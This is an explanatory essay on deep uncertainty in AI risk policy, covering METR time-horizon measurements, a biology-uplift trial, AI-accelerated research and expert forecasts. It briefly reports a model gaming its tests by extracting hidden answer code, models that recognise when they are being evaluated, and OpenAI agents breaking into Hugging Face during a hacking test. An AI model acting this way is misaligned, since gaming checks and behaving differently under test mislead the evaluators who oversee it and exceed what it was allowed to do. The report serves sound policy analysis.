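# How policymakers should respond to deep uncertainty about AI risks

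## What deep uncertainty means and who gathers the evidence

Governments are deciding what to do about general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI), meaning systems that can write, program, analyse and act across a wide range of tasks. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous these systems are and when any danger will arrive. For example, a minister might have to decide whether a company can release a new model when three competent advisers disagree about it. One, a biologist, thinks the model could talk an untrained person through making a pathogen. Another has read the same test results and thinks the hard part is laboratory skill and materials, which no chatbot supplies. The third thinks this model is harmless but expects its successor in two years to be dangerous. The minister can allow the release, forbid it, attach conditions or ask for more evidence, and any of these choices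 could turn out badly.

The case is partly real. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific survey initiated by governments, records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards after their own tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Such a result is hard to use because it doesn't show that a model is dangerous, still less that it is safe.

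### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Much of the later vocabulary goes back to the economist Frank Knight. His *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserves "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past records. It uses "uncertainty" for situations in which they don't, usually because the case is too unusual to belong to any group. The difference matters because a business can eliminate risk by pooling similar cases, which it can't do with a one-off venture. For example, some of a champagne maker's bottles burst every year, but the proportion hardly varies, so the maker treats the loss as a cost like wages and includes it in the price.

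Deep uncertainty is a broader idea. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the policy research institute RAND, apply the term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

- the model of how causes lead to effects;
- the probabilities of the things that the model leaves open;
- how to value the possible outcomes.

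This goes beyond Knight in two ways. First, policymakers may lack the model itself, not just a number to put into it. Second, deep uncertainty can come from disagreement as well as ignorance, so a minister faces it when advisers are each quite sure of different things.

A dispute from the 1970s shows what happens when experts lack an agreed model. *The Limits to Growth* relied on a computer simulation, World3, in which economic growth tended to outrun the planet's resources and then collapse. According to Lempert and colleagues, economists objected that World3 left out prices. When a resource runs short, its price rises, and people use less of it or find a substitute. Other critics said that a modeller using the same equations in 1900 would have forecast ruin for the twentieth century, because nobody then could foresee the Green Revolution in farming. The two sides disagreed about which relationships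 belonged in the model, so better figures for the world's copper reserves would not have settled the argument, and no experiment could test the next hundred years of growth.

One respectable objection to these distinctions is that people can always put a number on their opinion and act on it. Knight largely agrees. He says that someone facing a single case turns a judgement into a fraction and regards it like any other probability, so for that one decision it makes no difference whether the odds are measured or guessed. It becomes a problem when a government builds a policy on the guess. Standard decision analysis weights each outcome by its probability and picks the option with the best average, and Lempert and colleagues point out that its advice holds only if the assumptions behind the probabilities hold.

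Suppose half of a minister's advisers put the chance of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 and half put it at 1 in 20. The average is about 1 in 40. Neither group believes that figure, and nearly all of it comes from the group with the higher estimate. If that group has the wrong model of how attacks happen, the average is useless. It is still worth asking advisers for numbers, but the minister needs to see how much they disagree, which a single average hides.

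### Four cases

Car insurance is an easy case. No insurer can say which drivers will crash this year, but it can predict the total number of claims. Suppose 5 per cent of drivers make a claim each year and a company covers 100,000 of them. If the crashes are independent of one another, the company should expect 5,000 claims, with a standard deviation of √(100,000 × 0.05 × 0.95), or about 69. In nineteen years out of twenty, the total will be within 3 per cent of the forecast. The company gets the 5 per cent figure by counting past claims, not by deducing it from first principles.

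A poker player can deduce some odds from the cards alone. In Texas hold'em, a player with two hearts in hand and two more among the three cards on the table has seen five cards. Nine of the 47 unseen cards are hearts, so the chance that the next card completes the flush is 9/47, or 19 per cent, and no record of past games could improve on that figure. To judge whether an opponent is bluffing, the player has to make what Knight called an estimate, a judgement with no proper class of similar cases behind it, unless the two have played together often enough to keep a tally. Knight writes in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that every gradation exists between an insurance table based on many cases and a wholly unique judgement.

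Before the first toss of a coin of unknown bias, a bettor can do no better than treat heads and tails as equally likely. But everyone agrees on how the coin works, with the same chance of heads on every toss. A hundred tosses will normally be enough to estimate that chance to within 10 percentage points, and 10,000 tosses to within one. This uncertainty is shallow because evidence is easy to gather and everyone knows in advance how precise the estimate will be after a given number of tosses.

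For an AI-assisted attack of a kind never seen before, the minister's advisers have no records to count and no deck of cards to reason from. They disagree about how such an attack could come about because, as Bengio and colleagues note, it remains difficult to assess how far material barriers still hold back people who want such weapons. So they have no shared basis for a probability. Even if they agreed on one, they might disagree about how to weigh a small chance of a great many deaths against the medical research that a withheld AI model would have sped up. Researchers can test pieces of the problem, such as whether the model gives correct instructions or whether novices who use it do better in a laboratory. These tests can provide evidence against one adviser's view or another's. But the advisers still have to judge how the pieces add up to an attack, and developers keep replacing the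 model being tested.

Some harms from AI, unlike the unseen attack, are already happening. Criminals use AI for scams, fraud and blackmail. Bengio and colleagues describe the occurrence of these harms as well documented, but systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited. To learn more about AI-assisted fraud, a government would mostly need to start counting cases, as car insurers count accidents.

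### How bad, and how soon

Advisers can agree about the size of a danger, such as an AI-run attack on a country's electricity network, but disagree about when it might occur, or the reverse. The two situations call for different preparations.

Suppose everyone expects capable attackers within a year, but estimates of the damage range from a blackout lasting an afternoon to one lasting two months. A minister would then know when to prepare but not how much. She should spend on measures that help at any scale and that she can expand, such as running the power network in separable sections, providing generators for hospitals, and arranging to borrow repair crews from neighbouring countries.

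Suppose everyone expects the two-month blackout, but estimates of the date run from next year to 2045. If she buys everything at once, fuel will spoil and equipment may be obsolete before anyone needs it. If she buys nothing, she is betting on a late date. She needs warning, from someone testing each new model for the relevant skills, and speed, from a standing contract that lets her order spare transformers as soon as a model shows them. This works only for preparations that take less time than the warning gives. If transformers take three years to deliver and the tests would give one year's notice, she has to order them now, without knowing the date.

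The timing of AI progress in general is highly uncertain. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has published scenarios for AI progress to 2030 that range from stagnation to acceleration. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, stresses that the OECD presents these as plausible futures without assigning them probabilities, and that it considers the current evidence too thin to rule any of them out.

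### The evidence dilemma and its ancestor

The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park, was finished on 5 December 2024. Before it was published in January, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3, including a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, and many other experts had thought was out of reach. Bengio (2025) added a note at the front of the report saying that policymakers will often have to weigh the benefits and risks of imminent advances without a large body of scientific evidence.

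In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma." They warn that a government that acts too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. They say the dilemma arises because capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects takes time to collect and assess.

The two errors are not equally easy to undo. A parliament can repeal a useless testing rule, though the firms and officials who have built their work around it will resist. But nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download, once copies are circulating. That is a reason to give more weight to early action on irreversible steps, but it doesn't justify caution in every case. Withholding a model can also cause irreversible loss if the model would have helped to find a treatment and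 patients die waiting for it.

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, described an older form of the problem in 1980. To avoid a technology's harms, people must know what they are while they can still change the technology. Early on, people can change it but do not know enough to justify doing so. Later, he wrote, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). His example was the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed its design and use, but they could not have foreseen the air pollution. Today the pollution is obvious, but the car is hard to change because cities, jobs and whole industries depend on it.

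The dilemma may be less strict than that. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, replies that most technologies fall somewhere between cars in 1908, whose effects were unknown, and cars today, which are hard to change. Someone introducing an electric car in 1990 could not foresee all its effects, but could foresee far more than the first car makers had. Since knowledge is a matter of degree, the useful task is to find out how much people can predict at each stage.

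Croy has a sharper objection to Collingridge's remedy, which was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and reverse cheaply. This flexibility costs money, and deciding how much to spend on it requires some idea of how likely and how serious the mistakes will be. Collingridge said nobody has that knowledge. The objection seems right, and it means that flexibility cannot replace foresight, though flexibility is still a sensible aim.

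AI has features of both the early and late stages in Collingridge's pattern. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI, so the technology as a whole is well on its way to the late stage, where change is difficult. But every new model brings back some of the ignorance of the early stage. The minister deciding on a release faces both problems: she does not know what the model can do, and an industry has already formed around the assumption that it will ship. What she can do about her ignorance depends on who produces the evidence and whether she can see it.

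### Who produces evidence, and what a government can do

Most of the direct evidence about a new model comes from its developer, who can test it before anyone else. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing risks as their models improve. But Bengio and colleagues observe that developers have incentives to keep important information proprietary. They also observe that most risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

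Third-party evaluators such as Apollo Research run their own tests, generally with whatever access the developer allows. Academics study publicly available models and publish their findings, often after the developer has moved on to a newer model. Some governments now have technical institutes that test advanced models, including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and CAISSI (called CAISI until 2026), a centre in the US Commerce Department.

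A government that wants more evidence than this can run tests itself, as UK AISI does, which requires equipment, access to the models and staff whom the companies also want to hire. It can commission research, for instance by paying a university to compare how novices perform in a laboratory with and without a model. It can also require developers to hand over test results or report incidents. This gives the government information that no outsider could produce, but only what the developer has made the effort to find out.

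Or it can convene experts to assess the existing evidence. The International AI Safety Report is an example. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and UK AISI supplied part of the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They made no policy recommendations. Convening is the cheapest of the four and the easiest to keep independent. But a panel judges evidence that others have already gathered, so where nobody has run the test, it can only report that the evidence is missing.

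The minister can use these sources together. A panel could identify the step where her advisers' models of an attack differ, and a commissioned trial could test that step. The company could be compelled to disclose what it saw in its own tests, and a government laboratory could repeat those tests on the version about to be released. None of this evidence would establish how many lives saved by faster research justify a given chance of disaster. That part of deep uncertainty is about values, and resolving it is up to her and the people who elected her government.

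Everyone in this debate would rely on technical experts. Those who want governments to collect evidence themselves want them to hire or fund people who can test a model, and those who would leave the work to the technical community still expect officials to read the results. They disagree about the mix, which depends on who chooses the questions, who pays, who may see the raw results and who can insist on an answer from a reluctant developer. A minister will want to hear from biologists in any case, but has to decide whether it matters if they work for the company, a university or the government.

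## Why uncertainty about the size and timing of AI risks persists

Advisers may still disagree about AI risks after a government pays for more tests, because the uncertainty has several causes. AI progress is hard to measure, and systems that do well in tests may do worse at real work. It is also unclear whether a dangerous capability will lead to harm. Developers keep the best data to themselves, and future risks depend partly on what governments do. More evidence could greatly reduce some of these sources of uncertainty but would have little effect on others.

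### Measuring progress

Much of the argument about timing relies on one chart from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models. It shows the length of tasks that models can handle, measured by the time a skilled human needs to complete them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 per cent time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than the time a model spends on them, which is usually several times shorter than the human's.

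To get the figure, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and computer security to attempt the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs each model six times on every task. Then it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and METR estimates a and b separately for each model. The model's chance of success is one half when log t = a/b, and that value of t is its time horizon.

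In January, METR (2026) fitted the trend again with a larger set of 228 tasks. The horizon doubled every 196.5 days if the data start in 2019, every 130.8 days if they start in 2023, and every 88.6 days if they start in 2024. The doubling time also depends on the tasks used. On METR's earlier set of 170 tasks, it was 108.9 days for the data since 2024. Switching to the new set raised the estimated horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 by 55 per cent and cut that of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent.

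These differences compound, so policymakers planning for late 2027 could defend either of two very different forecasts from the same METR data. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes. If that doubled every 196.5 days, it would grow about 13-fold in two years, to 70 hours, or less than two weeks of full-time work. If it doubled every 88.6 days, it would grow about 300-fold, to 1,600 hours, or about 40 weeks of full-time work.

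More data about old models would not show which rate to use, because that depends on whether the faster pace since 2024 will last. Only results from new models can show that, and new models have become harder to measure. In January, METR had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but it had timed humans on only five of them, and the times for the other 26 were estimates. METR's progress report for February (2026) describes even the larger set as nearly saturated, meaning that the best models could already do almost everything in it.

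The ranges have widened as a result. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model at the end of 2026 would reach about 24 hours, but by early March she thought this was much too low. Since May, METR has warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

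Cheating also makes a model's capabilities hard to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test instead of solving the task. In one case it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a horizon of about 11 hours. Excluding those attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes raises it to more than 270 hours. Every rule is flawed. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's skill, since it might have been able to work out the answer it stole, while counting cheating as success credits the model with a skill it never showed.

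METR considers none of the three numbers robust. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models, based partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That judgement seems sensible, but if testers rely on the trend when a measurement fails, they can't use that measurement to detect a change in the trend.

The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent change in the pace of progress over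 the years could come from models crossing easier and harder stretches of the scale.

METR published an update on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks that would take humans far longer than the old ones, and that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The full title of METR's own post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

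More evidence can help here. A funder could pay for longer tasks and for people to do them, though having three experts do a single 100-hour task would take 300 hours of paid work. The funder would also have to keep paying, since models had nearly exhausted METR's set of long tasks within weeks of the January update that more than doubled it.

### Tests and real work

Even perfect test results would not show how well an AI system performs outside the test. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when graders assess the whole result instead of running an automatic check. METR (2026) adds that most months-long projects require people to work together, while none of its tasks do.

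Developers have begun to publish figures from their own work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the completion rate of the company's coding agents rose between March and October from 23 to 46 per cent on research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Results varied widely by type of work, with agents succeeding 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

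On that evidence, an OpenAI agent in October succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, while METR had estimated that a model from the previous February could do the same on tasks of about 12 hours. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using the length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time. For real work, he finds a length of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI.

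These ratios probably overstate the gap. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam says that a specialist might be up to ten times faster. If specialists are ten times faster, the ratios fall to about four and three. Naam is also comparing real work with an estimate derived from a general capability index, because METR had no reliable measurement for the newest models. OpenAI's success rates also depend on what its staff choose to delegate. If they delegate harder work as the models improve, the rates will understate progress.

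The gap still seems real, and it matters differently for different risks. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, works best where a computer can check the answer and is harder to apply to choosing a research direction. When METR asked models to design new evaluations for its November update, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. If AI research needs that sort of judgement, it may take longer to automate than the coding results suggest.

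An attacker may care less about reliability than a business, which would not hire a programmer who failed nine times out of ten. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. Twenty attempts give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), which might be enough for a criminal who can retry unnoticed.

Some models can also tell when they are in a test, so good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

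Records of real use could close much of this gap. OpenAI's monthly success rates are the right kind of evidence, and other companies could collect the same for customer service or accounting. But these records only become available after a model is released, so a minister deciding on a release has test results for the new model and field results only for the old one. She can use the gap between the old model's test and field results as a rough correction, provided the new model fails in similar ways.

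### From capability to harm

The biologist's claim that a model could help an untrained person make a pathogen was about people as well as software. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested a similar claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. The participants' five tasks together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no protocols or human guidance.

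The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet plus the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The chatbots ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The assessors did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was completion of the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless stand-in virus.

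Four people with chatbots completed all three tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent), a difference that was not close to statistically significant. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the chatbot group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, but this difference fell just short of significance. Participants with chatbots struggled most with assembling DNA, where the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

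Other results from the trial leave open the possibility that the sceptical adviser is wrong. The chatbot group got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the trial, and estimate that chatbots multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots could therefore modestly reduce a novice's chance of success or more than double it. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold effect in novices using those models, but the minister can't tell from it whether the effect is zero or large enough to worry about.

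A bigger trial would narrow the interval. By the standard formula, it would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 5 to 10 per cent, using a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. That is nearly six times the size of this trial, in which each participant had 39 four-hour laboratory sessions.

The other problem is the 180 days between the end of the laboratory work on 22 August 2025 and the paper's date of 18 February 2026. At METR's fastest rate, the length of software tasks that AI models can complete would have doubled twice in that time. The models' abilities in biology may not improve as quickly, but all three companies had replaced their leading models by the time of the paper. A trial with current models could answer the question again, but only for a while.

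There are further steps between a skilled user and actual harm. People have to adopt a system and learn to use it well, and organisations have to change how they work. These changes can take years and happen unevenly, even in favourable conditions. In October the median researcher at OpenAI used about $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, while the heaviest tenth each used $23,000 or more, even though they all work at the same company and in the same field. A hospital or a criminal gang could be much further behind, or could have one enthusiast who is far ahead.

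Malicious users are the hardest group to study. They don't volunteer for trials, and they may be more patient or better funded than the undergraduates who do. A developer can monitor its own service for misuse but can't see what someone does with an open-weight model on a private computer. Governments can't count the plots that people abandoned because a chatbot didn't help, or those still in preparation.

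A few years without a particular type of attack are weak evidence that the risk is low. If attacks occur independently at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in four years is e^−4r, which stays above 5 per cent until r reaches about 0.75. Four years without an attack are therefore compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a true rate of about three attacks every four years. This calculation also assumes a constant rate, which is doubtful when the tools improve each year. Trials and incident records can therefore reduce uncertainty about the steps towards an attack, but they reduce it much less for the rarest and worst events.

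### What only developers know

Usually only the developer knows how its unreleased models perform, how much computing power went into them and how much of the research was done by AI. Outsiders' lack of this information matters most for predicting timing, because AI that speeds up AI research would make every later danger arrive sooner.

Anthropic's own statements in 2026 show how hard this is to judge from outside. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company reported that its model Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Yet in its August risk report, the company said it did not believe that AI had doubled the pace of its progress. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic had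 chosen this point, two years of progress in one, as the line by which it planned to have tightened its security and monitoring. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the building of their successors.)

The two statements can both be true. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the other 74 per cent took as long as before, the pace would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or about 1.35, well short of doubling. In practice AI also helps with the work it doesn't lead, so the share it leads is a poor guide to the overall speed.

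Anthropic then let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November, and the blogger thezvi quotes its main conclusions in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR concluded that, as of October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Cotra thinks the company has already passed the threshold it set for itself.

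The range makes a large difference to when a dangerous capability would arrive. If it was six years away at the old pace, it would take 4.6 years at 1.3 times that pace, three years at twice that pace and two years at three times, even if the speed-up grows no further.

The central figure may be too high. *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's caveats that the index behind the figure covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The figure may also be too low as a guide to the coming year if AI takes over more of the research. The cause of the current speed-up is also disputed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible, and attributes about 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis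 Garicano suggesting that spending and other inputs explain much of it.

OpenAI reports a much smaller change. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the company says its leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on a general index of AI capability. The research organisation Epoch AI, which created the index, puts progress since late 2024 at 14 points a year, so the speed-up is less than a fifth. The two companies may really have sped up by different amounts, since Anthropic spent part of the period catching up, or they may measure progress differently.

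Outsiders cannot check which explanation is right. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable worry if the aim is to avoid accelerating the technology, but the removal leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. According to Infobae, METR's estimate was higher than the speed-up of 1.7 that Anthropic had earlier published from the same index, because METR's included unreleased models.

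The figures companies do publish are often weaker evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said its best internal model made them around twelve times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. A researcher who writes code twelve times as fast but spends half her day waiting for experiments gets less than twice as much done. In a wider survey by METR (2026), respondents thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own employees gave the lowest answers of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier studies in which people overestimated their gains.

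Code counts are also an imperfect measure of how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree. Earlier that year, METR (2026) reviewed the AI research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey.

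Undisclosed evidence should be the easiest cause of uncertainty to reduce, because much of that evidence already exists. But disclosure would only tell a government what the developer already knows. METR says that its researchers and Anthropic's, who have seen the unredacted data, remain significantly uncertain about how to interpret it.

### A future that depends on the response

Uncertainty also persists because AI risks depend partly on decisions that people have yet to make. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent working on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and that growth accelerated significantly after its response to the incident. A forecast made in June based on OpenAI's safety effort at the time would have missed this acceleration.

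Politics can alter the timing even more. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in developing frontier models. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed him, while Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia and President Donald Trump disagreed. Whether a given capability arrives in 2027 or 2030 may depend on which side prevails, and researchers cannot learn that by testing current models. Expert forecasts may differ by years partly because experts make different guesses about politics.

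Policy responses also change what happens next, so later data may not show how large the original risk was. Suppose an adviser warns of a two-month blackout, the minister has the power network divided into separable sections, and no long blackout follows. The warning may have been wrong, or the work may have prevented the blackout. Attackers also respond to policy, so protecting power stations may lead them to target water companies instead.

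A minister can reduce some of this uncertainty by asking for conditional forecasts. The answer to "How likely is a serious attack by 2030?" depends on both how the technology works and what governments do about it. To separate the two, she can ask how likely an attack is if developers must test for the relevant skill before release, and how likely it is if they need not. She needs the difference between those answers to make her decision. Comparing countries that adopt different rules could later improve the forecasts, though only roughly, because models and attackers cross borders. The uncertainty about her own choice ends, for her and for everyone trying to predict it, when she decides rather than when new evidence arrives.

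| Cause | Size or timing | Can more evidence reduce it? | What evidence would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is hard to measure | Mostly timing | Yes, but testers must repeat the work as models improve | Longer tasks, more human timings, agreed rules for counting cheating |
| Tests differ from real work | Both | Largely, though often only after release | Success rates on everyday work, broken down by type of task |
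| Capability may not lead to harm | Mostly size; slow adoption also affects timing | In part; least for attacks without precedent | Larger trials with current models, data on adoption, counts of incidents |
| Developers hold key data | Mostly timing | Yes for outsiders; less so for what puzzles the developers too | Access to internal test scores, computing use and records of AI-led research |
| The future depends on responses | Both | Only slightly before people decide | Forecasts conditional on a stated policy, comparisons between countries |

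## What expert judgement can and cannot settle

When ministers can't measure the risks of a bridge or a vaccine themselves, they rely on engineers and doctors, who mostly agree and can draw on long records of success and failure. With AI, a minister would first have to decide which experts to believe. She would also have to word her question carefully, because the definitions in it can change the answer by decades.

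### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It puts the same questions to "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the survey from April and May 2026.

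The institute asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term that it defined strictly. A commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

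Someone who held both of the median expert's views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40 per cent, and would not reach even odds until some time between 2050 and 2065. It would therefore be a misreading to summarise these views as "experts expect AGI by 2050".

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, instead forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. The group's dates moved slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), after it revised the model.

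By 2024, the combined forecast of more than 1,300 people on the forecasting website Metaculus was a 96 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. The question's terms defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

One person could consistently hold all three views, expecting AI to replace an AI company's programmers in 2028, to pass the exams well before 2040 and to outdo nearly all office workers in 2050. The forecasters probably do disagree about how soon the office-work milestone will follow the other two. But a minister who saw only the dates would think they disagreed far more than they do.

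The institute also asked experts to forecast the longest task, in human working time, that any AI model would complete with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, according to METR's measurements. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median forecast was 18 minutes higher than that, with seven months of the year remaining.

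The same experts did not expect a model to reach eight hours until 2030. Even at the slowest of METR's three trend rates, a doubling every 196.5 days, models would go from 3.1 hours to eight in about nine months. The comparison is rough because METR calculated those rates for tasks that models complete half the time, but the median expert can be right only if progress on this measure slows sharply.

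### Two attempts to make forecasters agree

Experts may disagree because they have never had to listen to each other. The institute tested this in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters. Participants made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another, and the organisers paid those who succeeded. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to reward accuracy, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting each other's answers.

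Few people had changed their minds by the end, when the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent. AI experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter of them at 0.25 per cent or below and a quarter at 12 per cent or above.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence impartially. They argue that it is less puzzling if participants looked for support for what they already believed once they were unlikely to be proved wrong soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried the others were.

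Participants who commented on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave a more mundane explanation. The discussion took place in written threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time their memory of the original reasoning had faded. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

In a second study, participants had more time and could talk to each other. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two AI experts. The worried participants were all experts, and the researchers found them through the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and the effective altruism movement, which has long taken AI risk seriously.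 Both groups read background material, debated online and held video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

Their main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or annual world output below $1 trillion.

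| Median chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Even the drop in the worried group's estimates owed little to the sceptics' arguments. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of those six said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap between them.

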